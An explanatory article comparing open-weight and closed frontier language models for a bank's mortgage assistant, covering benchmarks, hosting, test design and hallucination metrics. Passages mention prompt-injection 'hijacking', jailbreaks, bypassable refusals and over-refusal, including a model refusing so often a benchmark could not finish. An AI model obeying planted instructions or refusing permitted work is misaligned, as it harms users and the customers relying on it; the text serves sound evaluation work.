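# Comparing open-source and frontier language models on hallucination, bias and content safety in a domain assistant

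## The two kinds of model and the assistant built on them

A domain assistant is software that answers questions in one field, such as banking, medicine or law. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to write plausible replies to the text it receives. Few organisations train their own model. A bank, for example, can download one that someone else trained and run it on its own machines, or it can pay to send each customer's question to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Either way, the assistant may give customers false information, treat them differently because of who they are, or help someone commit fraud.

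"Open-source" describes who can get a model, and "frontier" describes how strong it is. People often treat the two terms as alternatives, which causes a good deal of the confusion in published comparisons.

### Access and strength

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, as far as its licence allows. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, defines open-weight models the same way and adds that they are also commonly called "open source".

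Strictly, an open-source model is one whose developer has also released the training code and the training data. Hardly any well-known model qualifies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the account of training data that the definition asks for. Full releases do exist, and Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) notes that some licences restrict commercial use. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores access and disclosure separately, with up to 6 points for a model's availability and licence and up to 12 for disclosure about how the developer trained it.

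A bank that has only the model's weights can run, alter and probe the model, but it can't look up whether the training data contained the bank's test questions or a list of its mortgage fees from 2019.

A closed model is one that customers can use only through a provider's service. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a typical example. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, its weights are unavailable, OpenAI has not disclosed its size, and three companies offer it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

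A frontier model is one of the strongest of its time. All current frontier models are closed, but not all closed models are frontier models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models in October, the closed Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 on the firm's Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Scores vary even more among open-weight models. A small one that did well for its size scored 11, according to Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (2026).

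Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows that whether a model's weights are public is separate from how capable it is. Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model was closed for those twelve days and then became open-weight, with no change in its capabilities.

### How far the best open-weight models trail

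In early December 2026, the gap between the two kinds of model on the Intelligence Index is 19 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), while Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) is the source for the closed runners-up.

| Model | Access | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
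| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | Open-weight | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open-weight | 20 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives August scores of 60 for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 scores lower now because the index changed, not because the model got worse. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tests, with 60% of the weight on private questions or withheld answers, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Fable 5.2 widened it to 19 in November. The October jump could mean that the old tests had become too easy to separate strong models, or that some models had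 effectively seen the old questions in training. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, released in June, and found it about level with a closed model from the previous December. Together, these results suggest a lag of about three to six months.

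Users notice less of a difference than either measure suggests. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, with a rating of 1527. The highest-ranked Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3, had 1488. If the ratings follow the standard Elo formula, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. Votes reflect taste as much as correctness, so the ratings are weak evidence about whether a model invents fees.

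The 19-point gap probably matters less to a bank than it first appears. Half the index covers coding and science, including research-level physics. Resistance to hallucination counts for 5%, and none of the nine tests measures bias or the handling of harmful requests. The version Artificial Analysis listed in August included a banking test, but the present version has none. The gap also varies by test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions, against 68% for the leader, but it ranked first among all models on a test of work in a computer terminal.

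The top scores also come from settings that are too slow for customers. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes nearly four minutes to begin an answer. Reducing the effort lowers the score sharply. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its highest setting and 35 on its lowest, the same score as Tencent Hy4. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a great deal of hardware. A bank with modest machines might instead run a model such as Qwen3.8 27B, which is about a hundredth of the size and scores 20. The relevant comparison is between the two models the bank would actually use, at the settings it would use.

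### One question on its way through the assistant

A customer of an imaginary bank has £200,000 left to pay on her mortgage and is in the second year of a five-year fixed rate. She asks in the bank's chat window what the penalty would be for paying the mortgage off early. The bank's terms set an early repayment charge of 5% of the amount repaid in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on down to 1% in the fifth. The right answer is 4% of £200,000, or £8,000.

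The software places a set of instructions written by the bank, often called a system prompt, in front of her question and every other. Here the bank might instruct the model to answer only from the bank's documents, give no opinion on whether early repayment is wise, and refer anyone who mentions money trouble to a member of staff.

The bank's current charges are probably not in the general text the model was trained on, so the software next searches the bank's documents for them. It has already split the documents into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It now converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. This lets a question about a "penalty" match a passage headed "early repayment charge". This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because the customer has logged in, the software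 also fetches her balance and the start date of her fixed rate.

The model receives all of this as one long text. To write its reply, it only has to find the right row of the table, apply it to the right balance, and state the result clearly.

Filters are separate programs, often small classifiers, that check the question before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the customer. The bank might use one to catch messages that try to override its instructions, and another to stop replies that contain someone else's account details or a sum that isn't in the documents. The last part of the assistant is the handover to a human, which happens when the search finds nothing useful, a filter stops the reply, or the customer asks for a person.

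A mistake in an early step carries through to the answer. Suppose the search returns the terms of a mortgage that the bank withdrew two years ago, and those terms include a 6% charge in the second year. A model that reads the passage perfectly will then give the customer the wrong figure, £12,000. A stronger model may not help her unless it takes the date into account.

### What the bank controls

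Besides using its own machines or a closed service, the bank can pay a hosting company to run open weights. Control divides roughly as follows.

| Part | Open weights, own machines | Open weights, rented host | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Bank | Bank | Bank, within the provider's rules |
| Document search | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| Weights and further training | Bank, within the licence | Bank, if the host accepts altered weights | Provider; the bank gets any tuning service on offer |
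| Numerical precision and default settings | Bank | Mostly the host | Provider, apart from a few exposed settings |
| Date of a version change | Bank | Bank, while the host keeps the model | Provider |
| Filters | Bank | Bank, plus any the host adds | Provider's own, plus the bank's |
| Human handover | Bank | Bank | Bank |

The bank builds much of the assistant itself whichever model it picks, and the main differences are in the weights and the filters. A bank that rents hosting for an open-weight model gives up some control over how the model runs. Artificial Analysis tests the same open-weight model at different hosting companies and compares each with a copy on its own machines. Some hosted versions are less accurate, for instance because the host stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A bank could therefore test one version of a model and serve its customers a slightly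 less accurate one under the same name.

The provider of a closed model decides when to change it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced it as the company's leading model. A bank that tested the September model would have to find out how long it would remain available, whereas a bank that had downloaded a model's weights could keep using the version it tested.

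*Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that closed providers screen traffic with their own filters, whereas downloaded weights come with none. Open-weight models usually have some refusals trained into them, but CAISI cautions that whoever hosts the model, here the bank, can get around these. A customer typing into a chat window can't change the weights, so the concern is what the bank's own engineers do to the model, perhaps without meaning any harm.

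### Three ways to fail the customer

A hallucination is a confident statement that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. Suppose the assistant gives the customer the correct £8,000 but adds a £295 "mortgage release fee" that appears in no document. She may budget for the fee or stay put because of it. When the documents don't contain the answer, the safe alternative is for the assistant to say so, which is called abstention.

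Demographic bias means that the assistant serves people differently because of a detail that should make no difference, such as a name, sex or ethnic background. For example, two customers named Emily Clarke and Fatima Hussain might have the same balance and fixed rate and ask the same question. Both get the £8,000 figure, but only Emily is told that the charge will fall to 3% if she waits until next year. Both replies are true, so a reviewer who read only one would pass it. A test for bias therefore needs to compare replies to counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that are identical except for the demographic detail.

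Content safety concerns requests that the assistant should refuse. Harmful compliance is when the assistant helps with such a request, for example by drafting a payslip that adds £15,000 to a customer's salary so that he can get a larger mortgage. Over-refusal is when the assistant refuses a request it should have helped with, such as a question from a customer whose broker has told her to round up her income and who wants to know whether that counts as fraud. A simple rule that blocks any message containing the word "fraud" would make both errors, because it would block her question and allow the payslip request.

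Now suppose the assistant gives one stock reply to everything, declining to help and offering to fetch a colleague.

| Measure | Reply to the early-repayment question | Reply to the payslip request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | Failure | Does not apply |
| Hallucination | Success | Does not apply |
| Over-refusal | Failure | Does not apply |
| Harmful compliance | Does not apply | Success |
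| Bias | Success, if both customers in the pair get it | Success, on the same condition |

An assistant that refused everybody would have a perfect record on hallucination, harmful compliance and bias, and it would be useless.

Models differ in how readily they attempt an answer, and this affects their scores. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of its questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Per hundred questions, the newer model got about 67 right and 24 wrong, and the older model about 65 right and 22 wrong. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives about 43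 for both.

They are level only if one invented fee does as much harm as one correct answer does good, as the subtraction assumes. If the bank thinks an invented fee does twice that much harm, the older model scores higher, by about 21 to 20.

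## Setting up a fair comparison

A bank comparing an open-weight model with a closed one must first choose between an as-deployed and a matched comparison. An as-deployed comparison tests each model with the filters and settings it would have in use, while a matched comparison keeps everything except the model the same.

In a hypothetical test of harmful compliance, a bank sends both models several hundred requests they should refuse, such as one for a forged payslip, and counts how often each model helps.

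| Model | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 12% | 4% |
| Closed model | 6% | 3% |

The bank had planned to run the open-weight model without a filter, while the closed service comes with its provider's filter. In that setup, the open-weight model helps with 12% of the requests and the closed model with 3%, a gap of 9 points. When both models have a filter, the gap is 1 point.

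The 9-point gap shows which of the two packages would do less harm if the bank deployed it as is, but not why, and it no longer holds once the bank adds a filter. The 1-point gap measures how much safety the bank would give up by choosing the open-weight model and filtering it properly.

How the 9 points divide between the model and the filter depends on which the bank changes first, because the filter and the closed model's own training catch many of the same requests. If the bank first replaces the open-weight model with the closed one, both without filters, the rate falls by 6 points, and adding the provider's filter then lowers it by another 3. If the bank first filters the open-weight model, the rate falls by 8 points, and changing the model then lowers it by only 1.

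Even the 1-point gap doesn't come from a strictly matched comparison, because the open-weight model has the bank's filter and the closed model has the provider's. The bank can put its own filter in front of both models, but it usually can't remove the provider's, so it may never be able to measure the closed model's unfiltered rate, which is the 6% in the table.

The meaning of "as deployed" also depends on who is deploying the model. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate answers collected from ten models through their ordinary web pages. That is a sensible way to study what the public sees. A bank would use the same models through an API, with its own instructions and documents, so it can learn little from those ratings about what its customers would get.

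### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different designs for different purposes. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. For the safety tests, it added no filter to this model, since the weights come with none, but left the providers' filters on for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, as they are for ordinary customers. The safety tests therefore used the same design that produced 12% against 3% in the invented example.

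For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading closed models with the filters off, so that a blocked answer wouldn't count as a lack of ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, couldn't finish its computer-security benchmark on it.

The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most computer security requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI told it to build working attacks on software without stating such a purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. In hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the model reads. GLM-5.2 resisted this better than other open-weight models but less well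 than the closed American ones.

All of this applies to the weights as run on CAISI's servers. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's service or anyone else's hosted copy, and it warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. A bank that planned to rent Z.ai's service, or to put its own filter on the weights, would need to run the safety tests again.

### What else differs between the models

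Filters are one of several factors that can be mistaken for a difference between open and closed models. How to control for each one depends on which design the bank has chosen.

| Difference | As-deployed test | Matched test |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Largest model the bank's machines can run, against the closed model it can afford | Similar sizes, if the provider discloses them |
| Release date | Both available on the day of the decision | Both released at about the same time |
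| Price | Full cost for the bank's own traffic | Same budget per question |
| Reasoning effort | The setting customers will get | Same limit on time or tokens |
| Prompt format | Wording tuned for each model | Same content, with equal tuning effort |
| Quantization | The precision the bank will serve | The precision the developer recommends |
| Host | The host the bank will use | The bank's own machines, checked against the developer's scores |

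In a test by the software firm Scott Logic, several of these are hard to separate. The firm had OpenAI's GPT-4o and five smaller open models write reports on a drug company's environmental claims, then used GPT-5 to check each statement against the company's sustainability report. GPT-5 found support for 96% of the DeepSeek model's statements and only 52% of GPT-4o's. But the open models had the whole document in their prompts, while GPT-4o received only the passages that OpenAI's search tool had selected. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was also older than the others. Scott Logic suggests the search tool as a possible explanation for the gap. To find out which model follows a document more faithfully, the firm would have had to put the same passages in both prompts.

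Release date matters partly because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff date. Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, dealt with this by asking four models only about years up to 2023, which the training data of all four covered. A bank's document search reduces this problem somewhat, but if it fails, a question about last month's interest rates will still favour the newer model.

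Findings also go out of date quickly. Four weeks after CAISI published its assessment, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3, and was withholding its weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safety controls. A bank choosing a model in September could not assume that July's refusal results still held.

Price per token is a poor basis for matching, because some models use far more tokens than others. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, use the cost of a correct answer instead:

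cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per question ÷ share answered correctly

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per question and gets 95% of questions right. Each correct answer then costs about 2.1 cents. An open-weight model that costs $2 per million tokens, uses 6,000 per question and gets 80% right costs 1.5 cents per correct answer, so the fivefold difference in price per token becomes a 1.4-fold difference per correct answer. This calculation treats a wrong answer only as wasted tokens, but an answer with a made-up fee could cost the bank much more.

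The average price per token depends on how much the assistant reads relative to how much it writes, because providers charge different rates for each. Gao and colleagues assume that an assistant with document search reads 20 tokens for each one it writes, while an ordinary chat assistant reads three. Seven of the ten services that ranked best for chat were not in the top ten for document search.

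Reasoning effort can matter more than the choice of model, as Claude Opus 5.5's poor score at its lowest effort setting showed. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum effort and gave the models the same token budget on its longer tasks. Tokens read counted for much less of that budget than tokens written. A bank might do better to set the limit in seconds, because its customers care about waiting time.

Prompt wording can also affect scores by more than the difference between two models. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On those three tests, GLM-5.2 finished within about one and a half points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that an open-weight model scored between 74% and 80% on a science test under different prompts and temperature settings (temperature controls how random the wording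 is), but with only 198 questions, that variation could have been chance. It is probably fairest to try the same number of prompts for each model on practice questions, and then keep the wording fixed for the actual test.

### Precision and hosting

Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to 8 bits or fewer. At 8 bits, the weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up about 27 gigabytes instead of 54. The rounding slightly changes the model's calculations, and how much this harms performance varies. Gao and colleagues tested 19 hosted copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six copies sold as 8-bit or "turbo" versions scored 5.5 points lower on one maths test than the 13 full-precision copies, and 9 points lower on a harder one. The two groups did not differ on simple general-knowledge questions.

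CAISI, by contrast, reproduced the developer's published scores for GLM-5.2 on a science test and a maths test using an 8-bit version, apparently the one Z.ai serves to its own users. Hosts that sell faster copies may change more than the precision, so rounding may not explain all 9 points. The *Token Arena* figures also need some care, because the paper gives the widest gap between hosts on the harder test as 12.5 points in its introduction and 9.5 in its results table. Neither comparison measured how 8-bit rounding affects refusals or invented fees. The bank should run its own questions at the precision it will serve and, if it has the hardware, once more at full precision.

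The program that runs a model also affects its score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on five popular serving programs and a reference program, at the same precision and on the same type of graphics card. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems under the reference program and 61.9% under Ollama. Hidden defaults explained much of the gap. By default, Ollama penalised repetition, which hurts long calculations, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points.

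The choice of program also changed the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, by 8.9 points for the DeepSeek model. Scores on short factual questions changed by no more than 1.4 points for any of the five models. This should reassure a bank only slightly, because working out a repayment charge is more like the maths problems. However, Pape and colleagues found that the five models kept the same order as under the reference program in 19 of 20 cases. The choice of serving program probably won't reverse a large gap between two models, but it could easily produce a gap of three points.

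Rented hosting also adds variation to a model's answers. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of many hosts, and set the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts, so using a single host would not have eliminated it. The labels never varied when the researchers ran the models on their own hardware.

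Differences between hosts can also cause errors that look like hallucination. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that list prices for an open-weight model mostly stayed near the developer's own, while speed, error handling and the amount of text a host would accept varied much more. If a host cuts off the last of the retrieved passages, the model may guess at a charge listed there, and the bank will blame the model for an error the host caused.

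Tests run soon after a model's release deserve extra suspicion. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted an early comparison of gpt-oss-120b hosts by Artificial Analysis. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports that Amazon's copy scored 6.3 points below the best host's on a science test, but adds that later reports show higher scores.

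Moonshot writes in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it learned "the hard way" that releasing weights doesn't ensure that others run them correctly. It now publishes a tool that lets customers compare a host's scores with those of Moonshot's own service. A bank can also reproduce a few of the developer's scores, as CAISI did, before it trusts its own results.

### Models that change during the test

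A comparison may take weeks, and a service can change in that time. Providers often offer both a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and a general name that always points to the newest one. The obvious precaution is to request the dated version, which is known as version pinning.

Fixing the exact model version is easy to neglect, even with open weights. Hung chose open-weight models so that other researchers could repeat the study exactly, but accessed them through hosting services. A few early questions to one model went to a different host's 8-bit copy. Some questions to a second model went to a version whose name suggests July 2025, although Hung describes the model as an April release. For a third, Hung used the name "mistral-large-latest", which may point to a different model by the time anyone repeats the study.

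Pinning also doesn't stop the provider of a closed service from changing much of it, including its filters, hidden instructions and machines. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. In the same year, xAI's Grok had three incidents on X after rogue employees or bad updates altered its system prompt.

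Silent changes may nevertheless be more common among hosted open-weight models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services for over four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. Sudden shifts in these probabilities pointed to 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring; at the average rate for all services, there would have been about six. That is good evidence that those models were stable, but the study covers only services that reveal the probabilities, and it predates all of today's leading models.

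Some of the changes are drastic. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, had started sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It announced this in its public changelog, which a customer could miss.

The host also makes a large difference. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tracked one Kimi model on several hosts in November 2025. The model stayed stable on Moonshot's own service, but nearly every check on another host, DeepInfra, detected a change.

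A model will reliably stay the same only if the bank runs the weights on its own machines with a fixed serving program. If either model runs on a rented service, the bank should alternate questions between the two models over the same days, instead of testing one in March and the other in May. It should also keep every raw answer with its date, the exact model name and any version code that the service returns.

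The bank can check whether the model or how it is served has changed by repeating a fixed set of short questions throughout the test. It has to compare the whole distribution of replies with an earlier batch, because individual replies vary even when nothing has changed. The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built sends 800 very short requests per check. In trials, it detected a new model version, a lower precision or a different serving program at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. If the distribution of replies shifts during the test, the bank should start the comparison again.

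### Building the test set

The best source of questions is what customers have already asked. Customers misspell words, leave out details and ask two things at once, which people who write test questions tend not to do. The bank can take questions from its chat logs, remove names and account numbers, and sort them by topic. It should then oversample rare questions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as those about missed payments or a death in the family.

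People who know the field should write the answers and help design the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, learned this from 64 questions about voting and medicine. They wrote the medical questions themselves and brought in a physician to answer them. He made many claims and cited nothing, and when they pressed him for a source, he said "med school." Largely because of these uncited claims, their automatic measures rated his answers as considerably more hallucinated than those of GPT-3.5, an old and weak model.

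Norman and colleagues attribute the problem to involving the expert late, but the measures seem to have contributed at least as much, and one doctor is a small sample. Either way, the bank can avoid the problem by asking its mortgage specialists to attach the passage that supports each answer.

A short list of what a reply must and must not contain works better than a polished model answer. For the early-repayment question, the reply must give £8,000 and must not mention any other fee. Raters in the study by Aledhari and colleagues instead judged how closely each reply followed one expert-checked answer. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all deviated from it by about 80%, whereas random ratings would have averaged 50%. As the researchers acknowledge, a reply can differ from the reference and still be correct.

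Some questions should have no answer in the documents, because otherwise the test would not penalize a model for always guessing. A simple way to make one is to delete the passage that answers an existing question. For example, the assistant should answer £8,000 when the table of charges is in the collection, but say that it doesn't know once the table is removed. The bank can also leave the withdrawn mortgage terms in the collection to see whether the assistant quotes the old 6% charge.

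Requests that the assistant should refuse need careful wording. CAISI used 30 computer-security requests with a clearly malicious purpose, because many tasks in that field are also legitimate work. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. SaferAI tested the same model on a separate set of offensive-security and biology tasks, and The Next Web reports that the model refused none. Both results could be explained if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states bad intent, which its behaviour on CAISI's attack-building tasks also suggests.

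A bank that tested only requests such as "help me commit mortgage fraud" could miss how a model responds to a customer who asks for a payslip with a higher salary on it. The bank needs to test a range of requests on each subject. One customer might ask how lenders check payslips, another whether her broker may round up her income, and another for a forged payslip. Before anyone sees a model's reply, compliance staff should decide which of these requests the assistant should refuse.

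Finally, the bank should keep most of its questions unpublished, because published ones may end up in models' training data. On a public test of fixing software bugs, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. On its own unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%. Exposure to the public questions could explain part of the difference between these gaps. But the two tests involve different tasks, and the gap was also wide on a public set of hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%.

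Norman and colleagues argue instead for making benchmarks public, because outsiders can't check a private one. A bank could publish its method and a few sample questions and hold back the rest. Its contract with a closed provider should also forbid training on the questions the bank sends.

The bank's own engineers can spoil a test as well, by adjusting the prompt until it suits the test questions. Norman and colleagues describe a team in a 2015 image-recognition contest that submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. The bank should set aside some questions for tuning and hold back the rest until the final run. It will need to hold back more questions if it wants to detect smaller differences.

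## Measuring factual error

A model can get a fact wrong because it never learned it properly, or because it departs from the documents it was given. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant when the Bank of England gained the power to set interest rates, and the assistant's documents don't cover this. If the model answers 1992, it has made an error of memory, since the correct year is 1997. The invented £295 "mortgage release fee" is an error against documents, because the model had the bank's list of charges and added one that wasn't on it.

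For each statement in a reply, the bank can check whether it is true and whether the supplied passages support it.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Passages support it | "The charge is £8,000", from the current table | "The charge is £12,000", from the terms of a withdrawn mortgage |
| Passages don't support it | "The Bank of England sets the base rate", which no passage mentions | "There is also a £295 release fee" |

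A test without documents can only count false statements, whereas a grounding test counts statements that the passages don't support. The £12,000 figure passes a grounding test, but the harmless remark about the base rate fails. A good grounding score therefore doesn't guarantee that customers get the right figures, so the bank needs to check both accuracy and grounding.

Errors against documents matter most for the mortgage assistant, because the bank's own files contain nearly everything it should say. Errors of memory matter most for an assistant that answers without a search, such as one that suggests software to programmers. A legal research assistant can make both kinds of error, since it reads the cases its search finds but may fill gaps with cases it recalls inaccurately.

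Memory also affects the search when the model writes its own search terms. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful. A mortgage assistant could make the same mistake with "ERC", which lenders use to mean "early repayment charge".

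### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent current test of memory. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the present version has 3,000 unpublished questions. Models answer in their own words, once per question, without a search or any other tool. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Three figures summarise the results:

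accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − right answers)

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Artificial Analysis now calls the index the "Net Score".

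These figures can put two models in opposite orders. Here are two invented models on 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong | 320 | 180 |
| Abstentions | 80 | 420 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 30% |
| Index | 28 | 22 |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 35% | 31% |

Model A knows more and has the higher index. Model B has a much lower hallucination rate because it usually abstains when it doesn't know. The last row is closest to what a customer would notice, though it isn't one of the benchmark's figures. When either model answers, it is wrong about a third of the time. The hallucination rates, 80% and 30%, make the two models look far more different than this error rate does.

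The choice again depends on how the bank weighs wrong answers against right ones. A gives 200 more right answers than B, but also 140 more wrong ones. B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.43 times (200 ÷ 140) as much harm as a right answer does good.

Leaderboards don't show a second threshold, the cost of a wrong answer above which a model does worse than an assistant that always abstains and scores zero. With 400 right answers and 180 wrong ones, B reaches that threshold when a wrong answer costs 2.22 times what a right one is worth. Above that, the bank would do better to send these questions to staff. If an invented fee leads to a complaint that costs ten times what a right answer saves, neither model should answer questions this hard from memory. The calculation treats an abstention as free, which isn't quite true because someone has to take the call.

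The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, but readers often mistake it for a share of all questions. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) is subtitled "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2", based on rates of 86% and 28%. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of questions not answered correctly. If GPT-5.5 got 60% right and GLM-5.2 got 25% right (made-up figures, since the post gives none), GLM-5.2 would give about 21 wrong answers per hundred and GPT-5.5 about 34, which is 1.6 times as many.

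### Current scores

The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and an index of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The June figures in the table, as quoted by arrowtsx.dev, come from an earlier set of questions.

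| Model | Access | Hallucination rate | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Closed | 4% | Late 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Closed | About 57% | Late 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 28% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 36% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 86% | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 94% | June 2026 |

In June, open-weight models had both the lowest and the highest rate of these four. The June figures warrant some caution because the same post gives 48% for Claude Fable 5, while Artificial Analysis later reported 63.6%, a large gap for one model name. The difference may come from effort settings or from how some questions were passed to another Claude model. All four of the June models also have successors now.

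The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is the same as the one between models A and B. The three highest index scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, so Gemini 4 Carbon can't score above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it therefore gets at most about 66% of questions right. At that limit, it would give between one and two wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12 for Fable. Gemini would then be the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. If Gemini's accuracy is only 55%, that threshold rises to about 2.4.

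A model that can answer few questions can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer the rest. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which covers the previous version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, though it is about a twenty-seventh the size of Qwen3.8 27B. A bank that ranked models on this rate alone would pick one that could answer almost none of its customers' questions.

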